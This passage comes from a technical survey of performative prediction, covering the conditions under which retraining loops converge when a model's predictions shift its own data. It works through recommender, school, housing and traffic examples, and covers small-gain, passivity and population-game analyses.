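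The small-gain theorem, applied in the 2-norm, shows that the gap between two copies of the loop vanishes, but not how fast. To recover the rate, one can divide the gap in round t by r^t, for some r between ρ and 1, and use the largest value over all rounds as the norm. In this norm a one-round delay has gain 1/r, so the loop gain is ρ/r. This is below 1, so the gap shrinks at least as fast as r^t. Since r can be arbitrarily close to ρ, this result is almost as strong as the 2020 theorem.

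The small-gain reading also shows where the condition is stricter than necessary. The condition multiplies the worst cases of the two blocks, even if the population never moves the data in the direction to which the learner is sensitive. In an example from Hardt, a new model radically changes which videos people watch but hardly affects how long they watch any given one. The data move a long way, so ε is large. But if the learner can fit the average watch time of each kind of video separately, the change in viewing affects only how often each kind appears in the data, and the best prediction for each kind stays the same. Such a loop may settle quickly even with ρ far above 1.

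When several learners share a population, a single number can also be too conservative. Mahrous and Di Pietro record in a matrix how far each learner's refit can move per unit change in each other learner's model. They require the matrix's spectral radius, its long-run growth factor under repeated multiplication, to be below 1. In a ring of four platforms where each refit moves by 0.8 times the change in its neighbour's model, the spectral radius is 0.8, so the ring meets the condition. It fails an older criterion, which requires the square root of the sum of squared entries to be below 1, because that value is 1.6. The proof gives each learner its own weight in the norm, much as the two-video example passed once errors in video B counted ten times as heavily.

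### A bound under outside drift

Some changes in the data have nothing to do with the model. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) contrasts an ageing population, which alters a hospital's data whatever software it uses, with a triage model that changes which patients arrive. In the two-block picture, ageing is a disturbance that enters between the population and the learner. A small-gain argument bounds its effect with little extra work, which is the main practical benefit of reading the convergence condition as a small-gain condition.

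Suppose that the training data in every round lie within a Wasserstein distance d of D(θ(t)), and let θ* be the stable model of the undisturbed loop. The data then lie within d + ε·‖θ(t) − θ*‖ of the data that θ* would induce. The learner multiplies this distance by at most β/γ, so

‖θ(t+1) − θ*‖ ≤ ρ·‖θ(t) − θ*‖ + (β/γ)·d

Repeating the step adds up a geometric series, and the steady error is at most

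(β/γ)·d / (1 − ρ)

With ε = 0.3, β = 2 and γ = 1, ρ is 0.6 and the bound is 2d/0.4 = 5d. A loop that starts at θ* can be off by 2d after one round, 3.2d after two and 3.92d after three. Without feedback the limit would be 2d, so the loop can make the error from the same disturbance up to 2.5 times as large. Raising ε to 0.45 raises ρ to 0.9 and the bound to 20d.

The bound is attainable. In the watch-time loop with k = 0.8, a permanent rise in the stable signal from 10 to 11 seconds raises the stable prediction from 50 to 55 seconds. This 5-second increase is exactly 1/(1 − 0.8) times the disturbance. Errors in the fit itself, such as those from a finite sample, enter after the learner, so they are not multiplied by β/γ. If each refit is within η of the ideal one, the total bound is ((β/γ)·d + η)/(1 − ρ), which has the same form as the earlier small-gain formula with two disturbances.

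The calculation above takes "d per round" to mean that the data never stray more than d from one fixed distribution map. If the map itself keeps moving by d every round, the stable model moves too, by up to (β/γ)·d/(1 − ρ) per round, and retraining lags behind it. Wood, Bianchin and Dall'Anese (2021), in *Online Projected Gradient Descent for Stochastic Optimization with Decision-Dependent Distributions*, bounded this lag for a learner that takes one gradient step per round. Their bound is the largest movement of the stable model per round, divided by 1 minus the contraction factor, and they identify it as a form of input-to-state stability. For full refits the same argument gives a lag of at most (β/γ)·d/(1 − ρ)², or 12.5d with the numbers above.

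An operator could easily miss most of this lag. If the stable signal in the watch-time loop rises by one second every round and k = 0.8, the deployed prediction eventually trails the current stable prediction by 25 seconds. But it differs from viewers' observed watch times by only 5 seconds, because the low prediction also lowers their watch times.

Outside data can also help the loop converge. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, model each round's data as a mixture in which a share α comes from a source that does not respond to the model. The contraction factor falls to (1 − α)·εβ/γ, so a loop with ρ = 1.2 contracts, with factor 0.9, if a quarter of its data come from outside. However, the stable model now moves whenever the outside source changes. Lee and Zrnic bound the total excess loss of retraining, relative to the moving stable model, by a constant times the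 total distance that model travels plus the initial error. The constant grows like 1 over 1 minus the contraction factor.

### How the assumptions fail

A jump in the population's response makes ε infinite, so the theorem does not apply to the schools example, where the outcome drops from 1 to 0 once the prediction exceeds 1/2 and retraining produces 0, 1, 0, 1 forever. No model can be stable there, because a refit under squared loss returns the outcome, so a stable prediction would have to be 0 or 1, and each of these leads to the other. The alternating models have a loss of 1 in every round, whereas leaving the prediction at 1/2 would give a loss of 1/4, the lowest possible.

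Farina and Perdomo regard such jumps as common. They cite data from public schools in Wisconsin, where a student's chance of graduating jumps at the score below which schools offer help, and they call the usual restrictions on the model's influence "patently false in practice". But outcomes can jump for individuals without jumping for the population. In the 0, 1, 0, 1 example, everyone has the same prediction, so everyone crosses the cutoff together. Suppose instead that students' scores are spread out, that raising every score by 0.01 moves 3% of students over the cutoff, and that help changes a student's chance of graduating by 20 percentage points. The change in scores then alters 0.6% of outcomes, so ε is about 0.6, as is ρ under squared loss. Whether cutoffs defeat the certificate depends on how many people are bunched near them, which has to be measured.

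Without strong convexity, the learner's gain has no finite bound. Suppose θ lies between −1 and 1, the loss is z·θ, and the population responds with z = εθ, where ε is positive. If the deployed model is θ = 1, z is slightly positive and retraining gives θ = −1. That makes z slightly negative, and retraining gives θ = 1 again. The models alternate between these extremes however small ε is. Neural networks also violate the assumption. Swapping two hidden units changes a network's parameters but not its predictions, so a best network usually has equally good counterparts elsewhere in parameter space, whereas a strongly convex loss has only one minimum. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) therefore makes the distribution map a function of the model's predictions instead of its parameters.

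The strong convexity assumption is a little weaker than it looks, since the proof uses only averages over the data. Lee and Zrnic point out that a loss can be non-convex for some individual examples, provided that its average over every distribution the loop might produce is strongly convex.

The remaining constant, β, becomes infinite when a small change in a data point causes a jump in the gradient. This happens if a platform records watch times but trains its model on whether each one exceeded 30 seconds. Watch times of 29.9 and 30.1 seconds are close together but get opposite labels. Treating the labelling as part of the population would make β finite, but the jump would reappear in ε.

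The argument fails at ρ = 1, and the loop may not converge. For example, with k = 1 the watch-time prediction rises by s every round. Some loops with a larger ρ can still be managed by other means.

### Stable models and optimal models

The theorem leads to a stable model, which need not be the performatively optimal one. The 2020 paper also bounds the distance between them. Suppose that moving a data point by one unit changes the loss by at most L. Then

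‖θ_optimal − θ_stable‖ ≤ 2Lε/γ

Let Δ be the distance between the stable and optimal models. The stable model minimizes loss on the data it induces, so by strong convexity the optimal model's loss on those data is higher by at least γΔ²/2. Deploying the optimal model moves the data by at most εΔ, which can lower its loss by at most LεΔ. Since the optimal model's loss on the data it induces is no higher than the stable model's loss on its own, LεΔ must be at least γΔ²/2, which gives Δ ≤ 2Lε/γ.

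This bound does not include the loop gain, and an example from Wood and colleagues shows how little the two are related. The loss is x² + z, where x is the decision and z is an outside cost with average μx. Retraining treats z as unaffected by x, so every refit returns x = 0. The gradient does not depend on z, so β and the loop gain are zero, and retraining reaches its stable point in a single round. The optimal decision is −μ/2. With μ = 4, its average loss is −4, compared with 0 at the stable point. This gap grows with the square of μ, so it can be arbitrarily large even though the loop gain is zero.

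Searching for the optimal model directly is harder. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that a model's loss on the data it induces is convex in the model if γ > 2εβ, which means a loop gain ρ < 1/2, and the distribution map meets a further condition. This condition holds, for example, when the loss is convex in the data and the model only shifts or rescales the data in a suitable way. The loop with ρ = 0.6 has a certificate that retraining converges, but the convexity result does not guarantee that its optimal model is easy to find.

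### Convergence to a point mass

A different line of work follows the data instead of the model. Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov (2024), in *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect*, study systems whose predictions mix with the data on which the next version trains, such as a house-price model that learns from sales it has influenced. They track the probability density f_t of the model's errors, meaning the differences between outcomes and predictions. For a single outcome, their limit theorem assumes that some fixed function g and a sequence of numbers ψ_t satisfy

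f_t(x) ≤ ψ_t·|g(ψ_t·x)|

in every round. If ψ_t grows without limit, this ceiling squeezes the errors into an ever narrower band, and their distribution converges to a point mass at zero. If ψ_t falls to zero, the errors spread out until any bounded range contains almost none of them. As a certificate the theorem is weak, because the squeezing is already in the assumption. Its use is in describing where such loops can end up.

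A model's prediction errors can shrink to zero while its predictions remain wrong. Suppose a buyer pays a weighted average of the model's prediction, with weight k_t, and an independent valuation, with weight 1 − k_t. For a certain kind of house, the independent valuations average $300,000, and the model first predicts $400,000. As buyers come to trust the model, k_t rises from 3/4 to 8/9, 15/16 and so on, following 1 − 1/(t + 1)² from t = 1. After ten refits, the average sale price differs from the prediction by about $380, but the prediction is still about $54,500 too high. In the limit, the differences between sale prices and predictions shrink to a point mass at zero, even across buyers, while the prediction converges to $350,000, which retains half of the model's original error.

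The loop gain in this example is k_t, which is below 1 in every round, but no single bound below 1 holds for all rounds, as the condition requires. If buyers' reliance on the model never exceeded 95%, each refit would remove at least 5% of the remaining error, and the prediction would return to $300,000.

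## What can be guaranteed when the model strongly influences its data?

When ρ exceeds 1, retraining may diverge even though a performatively stable model exists. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that computing such a model by any method is PPAD-hard in general. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, but no known algorithm solves all of them in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. The best-known problem in the class is finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player in a game gains by changing strategy alone.

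The hard loops have a simple form. The loss is quadratic, the data respond to the model by a linear rule plus a constant, and each of the model's d parameters must lie between 0 and 1. Without those limits, the stable model would solve d linear equations, but with them each parameter may end up at 0, at 1 or somewhere between, which makes 3^d combinations, or about 3.5 billion for 20 parameters. The value of ρ at which hard loops appear depends on the accuracy required. If no alternative model may lower the loss by more than 0.001 (to first order), hard loops already exist with ρ of at most about 1.07.

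Anagnostides and colleagues also prove a lower bound that doesn't depend on any assumption about PPAD. If a developer can learn about the population only by deploying models and refitting, the number of refits needed can grow exponentially with d, even for ρ barely above 1. Mahrous and Di Pietro show that prediction error can also grow. They construct noisy loops with several learners and a loop gain slightly above 1, in which the total excess loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds, whatever retraining rule the learners follow. This growth lasts for on the order of 1/(loop gain − 1) rounds, or about 100 rounds at a gain of 1.01.

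These are worst cases, and many loops with ρ above 1 are easy to solve. But a developer who knows only that ρ is above 1 cannot rule out a hard one. Hardt avoids this problem by assuming more about the population and changing the learner. Farina and Perdomo let the population respond in any way, but guarantee only a weaker kind of stability.

### Lowering the gain with a penalty

Developers often add a ridge penalty to the loss, which charges a model for large predictions, to keep it from fitting noise. Hardt uses the same penalty to weaken feedback. In the watch-time loop, the learner now chooses the prediction f that minimises the average of

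(f − y)² + δ·f²

where δ ≥ 0 is the strength of the penalty. If ȳ is the average outcome, setting the derivative 2(f − ȳ) + 2δf to zero gives f = ȳ/(1 + δ). Since ȳ = s + k·h(t), the update is

h(t+1) = (s + k·h(t)) / (1 + δ)

The fixed point is s/(1 + δ − k), and each round multiplies the distance from it by k/(1 + δ). Retraining therefore converges from every starting point exactly when |k| < 1 + δ.

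In small-gain terms, the population still has gain |k|, but the penalty reduces the learner's gain from 1 to 1/(1 + δ). The 2020 theorem gives the same result, because the penalty raises the curvature γ from 2 to 2(1 + δ) and does not change β. The developer needs only an upper bound on |k| to choose a large enough δ. For positive feedback, Hardt's suggestion of δ = 2k keeps the loop gain below 1/2.

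In an example with k = 1.5 and two videos, the stable signal is 10 seconds for video A and 15 seconds for video B, the better video. The first model puts them in the wrong order, with 60 seconds for A and 20 seconds for B. With δ = 1, the loop gain is 0.75.

| Rounds | A, no penalty | B, no penalty | A, δ = 1 | B, δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 20 | 60 | 20 |
| 1 | 100 | 45 | 50 | 22.5 |
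| 2 | 160 | 82.5 | 42.5 | 24.4 |
| 6 | 891 | 540 | 27.1 | 28.2 |
| 10 | 4,593 | 2,853 | 22.3 | 29.4 |

Without the penalty, the predictions grow without limit and A always stays ahead. With the penalty, B overtakes A in the sixth round, and the predictions approach 20 and 30 seconds, the same ratio as the signals.

However, the penalised predictions are badly biased, each ending up at half the true average. When the platform predicts 20 seconds for A, people watch for 10 + 1.5 × 20 = 40 seconds. The limit isn't performatively stable either, since a refit without the penalty would predict 40 seconds for A. Nothing of value is lost here, because the loop's only performatively stable predictions are −20 and −30 seconds, which are impossible and rank the videos in the wrong order. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that in other loops, adding regularisation to force ρ below 1 could eliminate meaningful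 equilibria.

Hardt's formula requires a response that is linear apart from a constant, but the convergence argument needs only a bound on the incremental gain. In the earlier example of a 60-second video with k = 1.1, every positive signal led to a prediction of 60 seconds, and the model lost all information about quality. The capped response never has an incremental gain above 1.1, so a penalty of δ = 1 reduces the loop gain to at most 0.55. The prediction then settles at s/0.9, which is 11.1 seconds for s = 10 and 16.7 for s = 15. The observed watch times are 22 and 33 seconds, both below the cap, and the predictions again distinguish the two videos.

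### Fixing the scale of the predictions

A penalty works only if people respond to the size of the predictions. A platform that just sorts its videos by predicted watch time, for example, would show the same page after halving every prediction. When only the relative sizes of the predictions matter, Hardt proposes normalisation, in which the platform rescales all its predictions by a common factor after each refit so that their overall size is 1.

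Treat the predictions for all videos as one long vector f, and let its length ‖f‖ be the root mean square over a fixed reference mix of videos. The platform deploys z = f/‖f‖. Write the stable signal as α·f*, where f* has length 1 and α is the signal's strength. The average outcomes are then α·f* + k·z, and these become the next predictions before rescaling. If φ is the angle between z and f*, then for k ≥ 0

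tan(φ(t+1)/2) ≤ k/(α + k) · tan(φ(t)/2)

The derivation takes a few lines of trigonometry. Let r be the length of α·f* + k·z. This vector has a component α + k·cos φ along the signal and k·sin φ across it. Since tan(φ/2) = sin φ/(1 + cos φ), the tangent of the new half-angle is

k·sin φ / (r + α + k·cos φ)

A vector is at least as long as its component in any direction, and the component along z is k + α·cos φ. The denominator is therefore at least (α + k)(1 + cos φ), which gives the bound. The predictions converge to the direction of the signal from every starting direction except the one directly opposite.

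Hardt gives the example of a click that depends 90% on the platform's own ranking and 10% on the item's quality. With k = 9 and α = 1, the factor is 0.9. If the first model is at a right angle to the signal, meaning it carries no information about it, the retrained model is within 39 degrees of the signal after 10 rounds, 14 degrees after 20 and 5 degrees after 30. At a few dozen deployments a year, 30 rounds take about a year.

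Without normalisation, this loop would have a gain of 9. Near the limit, the vector before rescaling has length α + k, so rescaling divides it by α + k, as a ridge penalty with 1 + δ = α + k would. This divisor adjusts automatically to the strength of the loop, so the developer needs to know k and α only to predict how long convergence will take.

### Recovering a ranking

Both of Hardt's methods recover the stable signal only up to a common positive factor. This preserves the ranking of the videos, which may be all a platform needs, but a bank that sets interest rates by the probability of default needs the probability itself. With the ridge penalty, the developer could correct the scale if they knew k.

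The result also assumes that the population has a nonzero signal and that the average outcome equals the signal plus k times the deployed prediction. Hardt relaxes the linearity somewhat. For clicks, only the log-odds of a click need this form, provided that the platform trains with logistic loss. The mix of videos in the data may change by any amount, as long as no kind disappears (common support). If the platform stops showing a video altogether, it gets no data to correct a prediction that was too low.

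The assumption of a single k is probably the hardest to defend. Suppose δ = 1 again, but viewers of A respond strongly to prominence (k = 1.5) and viewers of B only mildly (k = 0.5). Both predictions still converge, because both loop gains are below 1. The prediction for A settles at 10/(2 − 1.5) = 20 seconds and the prediction for B at 15/(2 − 0.5) = 10 seconds, so the worse video permanently outranks the better one. Hardt notes that the stable point need not lie in the signal's direction when k varies from item to item. Normalisation doesn't remove the problem, since his extension of the angle bound to uneven feedback requires that the feedback leave the signal's direction unchanged. A bound on the largest k therefore certifies convergence but not a correct ranking, which requires k to be about equal across items.

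### Random mixtures of models

Farina and Perdomo make no assumptions about how the population responds. The developer deploys a mixture of models instead of a single one. Each time a prediction is needed, the system draws a model at random from a fixed list with fixed probabilities. The mixture is performatively stable if no single model would have a lower average loss on the data that the mixture induces.

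Such mixtures come from online learning, where an algorithm chooses a model each round and receives the loss afterwards. An algorithm's regret after T rounds is its total loss minus that of the best single model in hindsight. A no-regret algorithm's regret grows more slowly than T, even if an adversary picks every loss after seeing the model. Farina and Perdomo prove that an equal mixture of the T models deployed by any such algorithm is stable up to an error of regret/T, for every distribution map.

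The proof uses the data from each round t, which are drawn from D(θ(t)), where θ(t) is the deployed model. Regret compares the deployed models' losses on these data with those of one fixed alternative. The definition of a stable mixture makes the same comparison with averages in place of samples. The sampling errors have mean zero, so the two comparisons agree in expectation. The population's response can be arbitrarily abrupt or perverse, because the regret bound holds even when an adversary chooses the data.

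In the schools example, where the outcome is 1 for predictions up to 1/2 and 0 above it, no single model is stable, and neither is an equal mixture of the models 0 and 1. Models 0 and 1 each have a squared loss of 1 on the data they produce, while a constant prediction of 1/2 would have a loss of 1/4 on the combined data, so the mixture misses stability by 3/4.

An equal mixture of 1/2 and 0.51 does far better. The first model induces the outcome 1 and the second induces the outcome 0, so the data are again half ones and half zeros. The average loss is now 0.255, while the best single model still has a loss of 0.25, so the gap is only about 0.005.

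Retraining reaches such a mixture if the developer keeps the old data. With squared loss, a refit on the whole history returns the average of all outcomes so far. Starting from 0, the deployed models are

0, 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5, 1/2, 4/7, …

and they close in on 1/2. A mixture of the first 100 misses stability by about 0.025. When each refit uses only the latest round, the models alternate between 0 and 1 and the gap stays at 3/4. Keeping the history lowers the learner's gain, because the newest round makes up only 1/t of the data after t rounds. No small-gain argument covers this loop, though, since the population's incremental gain is unbounded at the cutoff.

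The guarantee holds for any population, but Farina and Perdomo show in a later paper that it can fail if the loss isn't convex. In their example, the outcome always equals the prediction, z = θ, and the loss is 1 − (z − θ)², so every model has the worst possible loss on its own data. For every mixture of models, either θ = 0 or θ = 1 would have an average loss at least 1/4 lower on the data the mixture produces. The training losses of neural networks generally aren't convex in the parameters, so the guarantee doesn't directly cover them.

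Reinforcement learning poses a different problem because a policy's choices determine which situations it meets next. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, constructs a case in which every mixture falls short of stability by at least a fixed amount, because an alternative policy may reach situations that the deployed policies seldom visit. Mandal's unconditional guarantee is for local stability, where one judges each alternative only on the situations that the deployed policies reach. To approach global stability, he has to limit how much policies can change the transitions between situations, and even then some error remains however long training continues. This limit is a sensitivity condition, though a weaker one than the 2020 theorem requires.

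### Counting deployments

With the no-regret method, the number of deployments needed grows as a power of 1/τ, where τ is the required accuracy (Farina and Perdomo write ε). For a general convex loss, it grows like 1/τ², which is a million at τ = 0.001, ignoring constants. The later paper reduces the number to about d·log(1/τ), where d is the number of parameters, up to further logarithmic factors.

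The new algorithm works like a binary search in d dimensions. It deploys a model, collects data, and measures the gradient of the loss on those data. The gradient defines a plane through the deployed model, and the algorithm discards the part of the search region on one side of that plane. Once the region is small enough, the algorithm stops deploying and uses the recorded gradients to compute weights that make a mixture of the deployed models stable. Farina and Perdomo also prove that when τ is below roughly 1/d, no algorithm can succeed with substantially fewer deployments in the worst case.

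For ten parameters and τ = 0.001, d·log(1/τ) is about 69. Even if the hidden constants were 1, a platform that deploys 36 times a year would need almost two years, and the population would have to respond the same way throughout. A model with millions of parameters would need millions of deployments, which is impractical. For such a model, the no-regret method can need fewer deployments at coarse accuracy, because its 1/τ² rate doesn't include d explicitly.

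The new method also helps with loops whose gain ρ is close to 1. At ρ = 0.99, plain retraining may need about 460 rounds to shrink an error a hundredfold. The number of deployments the new method needs doesn't depend on ρ. Under the 2020 assumptions with ρ ≤ 1, the average of the models in the mixture is itself an approximately stable model, even at ρ = 1, where plain retraining can fail. This result requires a slightly stricter form of mixture stability, which the algorithm can also achieve if each deployment collects enough data.

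### Stable on average

A bound on |k| together with a large enough δ is a full stability certificate, because it limits the size of every future prediction and implies that the first model's influence dies out. The condition for a stable mixture is easier to check, since it concerns only the learner and the loss. But it guarantees only an average over time and does not limit how far apart consecutive deployed models can be.

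One of Farina and Perdomo's counterexamples shows how much movement this allows. Predictions lie between 0 and 1, and the outcome is two thirds of the deployed prediction. The loop gain is 2/3, so plain retraining settles at 0, where the loss is zero. Suppose the developer instead deploys 0 in one round and 1 in the next three, and repeats this forever. A quarter of the outcomes are 0 and the rest are 2/3. The best single model for those data always predicts 1/2 and has an average squared error of 1/12, the same as the deployed models. So the schedule is a performatively stable mixture, even though its predictions keep switching between 0 and 1.

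Convergence of the deployed models doesn't help much either. In the schools example with the full history, the predictions converge to 1/2 but alternate between 1/2 and slightly more, so all the students get help in one round and none in the next. A monitor that tracked only the model would report convergence while the students' outcomes swung as widely as before.

### Does retraining correct bias or amplify it?

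Farina and Perdomo conclude that common algorithms such as gradient descent are "naturally stabilizing and prevent runaway feedback loops". Hardt likewise expects retraining to eventually settle on item quality, even when quality explains only a tenth of each click. He acknowledges the opposite worry that feedback amplifies a model's behaviour and causes harm, citing earlier work on predictive policing and recommender systems.

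The optimistic results apply to particular versions of retraining. Hardt's strong-feedback results require a penalty or normalisation. Plain retraining has neither, and in the table above, with k = 1.5, it makes the first model's mistake larger every round. Farina and Perdomo's method keeps all past data and randomises over past models. A company that refits on last month's data and deploys the newest model gets neither guarantee.

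A loop can also amplify differences while it converges. At the penalised fixed point, the average outcome is s·(1 + δ)/(1 + δ − k). With k = 1.5 and δ = 1, this is four times the signal, so videos whose signals differ by 5 seconds end up with watch times 20 seconds apart. A larger penalty reduces this multiplier, but it stays above 1 for any positive k below 1 + δ. Retraining can also converge to a signal that includes bias, such as viewers' prejudice against some creators.

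Self-fulfilling predictions show how a loop can be stable but unfair. Suppose a school gives a group of students advanced teaching only if their predicted success rate is above 1/2, and that every student succeeds with this teaching and fails without it. If the first prediction is 0.6, all the students succeed and the retrained model predicts 1 in every later round. If it is 0.4, they all fail and the model predicts 0 from then on. Both 0 and 1 are performatively stable, and the model makes no errors after the first round, so its regret stops growing. But two identical groups of students can have opposite results forever because of a small difference in the first model.

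## How do the direction, speed and memory of users' responses change the condition?

Most of the conditions so far are the same for k = 0.8 and k = −0.8, because a gain measures only the size of a response, not its direction. In the watch-time loop, k is positive and the prediction tends to fulfil itself. When k is negative, a prediction tends to defeat itself. For example, if a navigation app predicts a jam, some drivers take another road and the jam shrinks.

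### Partial updates

Direction matters most when a developer updates cautiously. Instead of replacing the old prediction with a full refit, the developer can move only a fraction η of the way towards it:

h(t+1) = (1 − η)·h(t) + η·(s + k·h(t))

The fixed point is still h* = s/(1 − k). Subtracting it from both sides shows that each round multiplies the error by

1 − η(1 − k)

The error shrinks if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which requires k < 1 and 0 < η < 2/(1 − k).

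Suppose the delay on a road is 50 − 1.5h minutes when the app forecasts a delay of h minutes. Then k = −1.5, the factor is 1 − 2.5η, and a forecast of 20 minutes proves correct. A full refit (η = 1) overshoots by more each time, while the forecasts converge for any η below 0.8. With η = 0.4 the factor is zero, and a single update brings the forecast to 20 minutes.

| Rounds | Full refit | η = 0.6 | η = 0.2 |
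|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.0 | 24.0 | 24.0 |
| 1 | 14.0 | 18.0 | 22.0 |
| 2 | 29.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 19.5 | 20.5 |
| 4 | 40.3 | 20.3 | 20.3 |

With k = 1.5, the factor is 1 + 0.5η, which exceeds 1 for every positive η, so smaller steps slow the divergence but cannot stop it. The ridge penalty could handle this loop because it moves the fixed point, whereas a partial update leaves the fixed point at −2s, an impossible watch time.

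Taking smaller update steps does not help a loop satisfy the small-gain theorem's condition. If outcomes stay constant, a partially updated prediction still converges to the same constant, so the learner's gain is 1 for every step size η up to 1. The loop gain therefore remains |k|, and k = −1.5 fails the condition however small the steps are.

Passivity, which takes direction into account, does certify the traffic loop. Let e be the forecast's distance from the fixed point and r the difference between the observed delay and the forecast. Each update adds η·r to the forecast, so

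e(t+1)² − e(t)² = 2η·r(t)·e(t) + η²·r(t)²

The population's response makes r = −(1 − k)·e, and therefore r·e = −r²/(1 − k). Substituting this and dividing by 2η gives

(e(t+1)² − e(t)²)/(2η) = −(1/(1 − k) − η/2)·r(t)²

The left side is the change in a stored energy, e²/(2η). On the right, 1/(1 − k) is the population's surplus of passivity, and η/2 is the deficit that the one-round delay creates in the learner. The energy falls whenever the surplus exceeds the deficit, which gives the same condition as before, η < 2/(1 − k). The calculation also works if k changes from round to round, as long as the fixed point does not move. If k never falls below −1.5 and stays below some limit smaller than 1, any η below 0.8 is safe.

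### Population games

Researchers have taken passivity furthest in the theory of population games, where the people in the loop are learning too. Each member of a large population uses one of several strategies, such as taking a particular road to work. A vector x records the share of people using each strategy, and the payoffs p = F(x) depend on those shares. A learning rule describes how people switch strategies as payoffs change, and the resulting shares feed back into the game. In a retraining loop, a platform's model would help set the payoffs, for instance by sending drivers to certain roads or viewers to certain kinds of video.

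The favourable case is a contractive game, in which

(x − y)·(F(x) − F(y)) ≤ 0

for every two vectors of shares x and y. Mabrok and Shamma (2016), in *Passivity Analysis of Higher Order Evolutionary Dynamics and Population Games*, describe such games, which they call stable games, as having "self-defeating externalities": when people switch, the strategy they adopt gains less than the one they abandon. Suppose that road A takes 10 + 20a minutes when a share a of drivers use it, and road B takes 15 + 20b minutes. At equilibrium, 62.5% of drivers use A and both roads take 22.5 minutes. If another 10% move to A, it becomes two minutes slower and B two minutes faster, and the product above is 0.1 × (−2) + (−0.1) × 2 = −0.4. The product would be positive if payoffs rose with use, as when a recommender favours whatever format most creators already copy.

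The matching condition on people is δ-passivity, which applies passivity to rates of change so that nobody needs to know the equilibrium in advance. A learning rule is δ-passive if there is a constant β such that

∫ (dx/dt)·(dp/dt) dt ≥ β

for every history of payoffs and over every period that begins at the start. Roughly, people must move towards strategies whose payoffs are rising. In a contractive game the same product is never positive, so a δ-passive rule and a contractive game fit together like two passive blocks in negative feedback. Several standard rules qualify. Under Smith's rule, people compare their strategy with another and switch at a rate proportional to the difference in payoff. Under the Brown–von Neumann–Nash rule, they switch to strategies that beat the population's average.

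The replicator rule, the standard model of imitation, is not δ-passive. It makes the share x_i of a strategy with payoff p_i grow at the rate x_i·(p_i − average payoff), so people adopt a strategy faster when more of them already use it. Suppose there are two strategies, and the first leads by 1 unit of payoff while its share x climbs from 50% to 90%. It then quickly falls 2 units behind, stays there until its share is back at 50%, and quickly regains its lead. The integral changes only during the two reversals, by x(1 − x) times half the change in the squared payoff gap. The first reversal adds 0.09 × 1.5 = 0.135 and the second subtracts 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375. Each cycle therefore lowers the integral by 0.24, so no constant β can bound it from below as the cycle repeats.

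Mabrok and Shamma prove that if a rule's linear approximation is not δ-passive, one can construct a game that has the required sign and still destabilises the rule. This game has memory, meaning that its payoffs depend on past shares as well as present ones. Their proof converts passivity into a gain condition. A linear system G is passive when (G − 1)/(G + 1) has gain at most 1, and any system with a larger gain can be destabilised by another system with gain below 1. A platform that retrains on last month's behaviour is also a game with memory, so a self-defeating response does not guarantee stability for every way users might learn.

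### Extensions to imitation and anticipation

Imitation is less of a problem if payoffs depend only on present shares. *Passivity, No-Regret, and Convergent Learning in Contractive Games* (Abdelraouf, Piliouras and Shamma, 2025) classifies learning rules by the kind of passivity they satisfy. The replicator rule is equilibrium-independent passive, meaning the integral of (p − p*)·(x − x*) has a lower bound for every constant payoff p* and matching equilibrium x*. In a strictly contractive game, where the defining product is zero only if x = y, this is enough for the shares to converge to the unique Nash equilibrium, as long as every strategy starts with some users.

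Their analysis also links passivity to regret, the quantity behind the random mixtures of models in the previous section. The replicator rule is passive from payoffs to the difference between x and any fixed strategy, so regret cannot exceed the energy stored at the start. Regret against always using strategy i is at most the natural logarithm of 1/x_i(0), or about 1.39 if four strategies start with equal shares.

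A lag breaks this guarantee. In one example, the payoffs to two strategies are sin t and −sin t, so either strategy alone averages zero. Replicator learners who react to a smoothed, delayed version of these payoffs average −0.106, and their regret grows forever. Anticipation, by contrast, can help. Abdelraouf and Shamma (2026) prove in *Can a Learner Regret Using a No–Regret Algorithm?* that a replicator rule that also responds to the trend in payoffs earns at least as much as the standard rule in every payoff environment.

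Jeng and Martins (2026), in *Learning in Large Populations With Anticipatory Payoffs*, assume much less about the population. People must on balance move towards higher payoffs, and they must stop moving exactly when they are all using a best strategy. Most of the rules studied so far qualify, including imitation combined with a small amount of direct comparison. The payoffs must instead satisfy a related property, counterclockwise dissipativity. For payoffs without memory, this means that a single function of the shares, called a potential, determines them all. Jeng and Martins construct a Lyapunov function that works for every qualifying rule, so a designer can bound the population's path without knowing how people learn. They apply it to a toll that rises when congestion is growing.

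This framework can also cover self-reinforcing payoffs, but the guarantee is weaker because the loop settles in a state that depends on where it started. If each of two video formats pays creators in proportion to its share, the payoffs have a potential, and the population converges to whichever format started ahead. None of these theorems establishes which rule real drivers, viewers or creators follow.

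### Populations with memory

Viewers form habits, and borrowers take time to learn what a lender rewards. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, replace the distribution map with a transition map, under which this round's data d(t) depend on both the deployed model and the previous round's data:

d(t) = Tr(d(t−1); θ(t))

They assume that moving either input by one unit moves the new data by at most ε, and they prove that retraining by full refits converges if

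ε(1 + β/γ) < 1

Without memory, the condition was εβ/γ < 1. Under squared loss β = γ, so memory lowers the limit on ε from 1 to 1/2. An example from Brown and colleagues shows that the stricter limit is necessary. If the outcome is 1 + ε·(previous outcome) + ε·(prediction), each refit multiplies the last change in the prediction by 2ε, so the loop diverges for any ε above 1/2.

The new condition is the old one with the population's long-run response in place of its immediate response. Suppose the developer changes the model by one unit and then keeps it fixed. The data move by up to ε in the first round, a further ε² in the second, and ε/(1 − ε) in total. Replacing ε with ε/(1 − ε) in εβ/γ < 1 and rearranging gives the condition of Brown and colleagues. The same substitution in the earlier bound on the distance between stable and optimal models, 2Lε/γ, gives their bound, 2Lε/(γ(1 − ε)). The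 optimal model is now the one with the lowest loss after the population has settled.

Short experiments can therefore be misleading. Let average watch time be

y(t) = s + m·y(t−1) + k·h(t)

where m measures the strength of habit. With m = 0.5 and k = 0.6, a platform that measures how viewers react in the first round finds a feedback coefficient of 0.6, which looks safe. The long-run response is 0.6/(1 − 0.5) = 1.2, and under full refits the gap between two copies of the loop grows by 10% every round.

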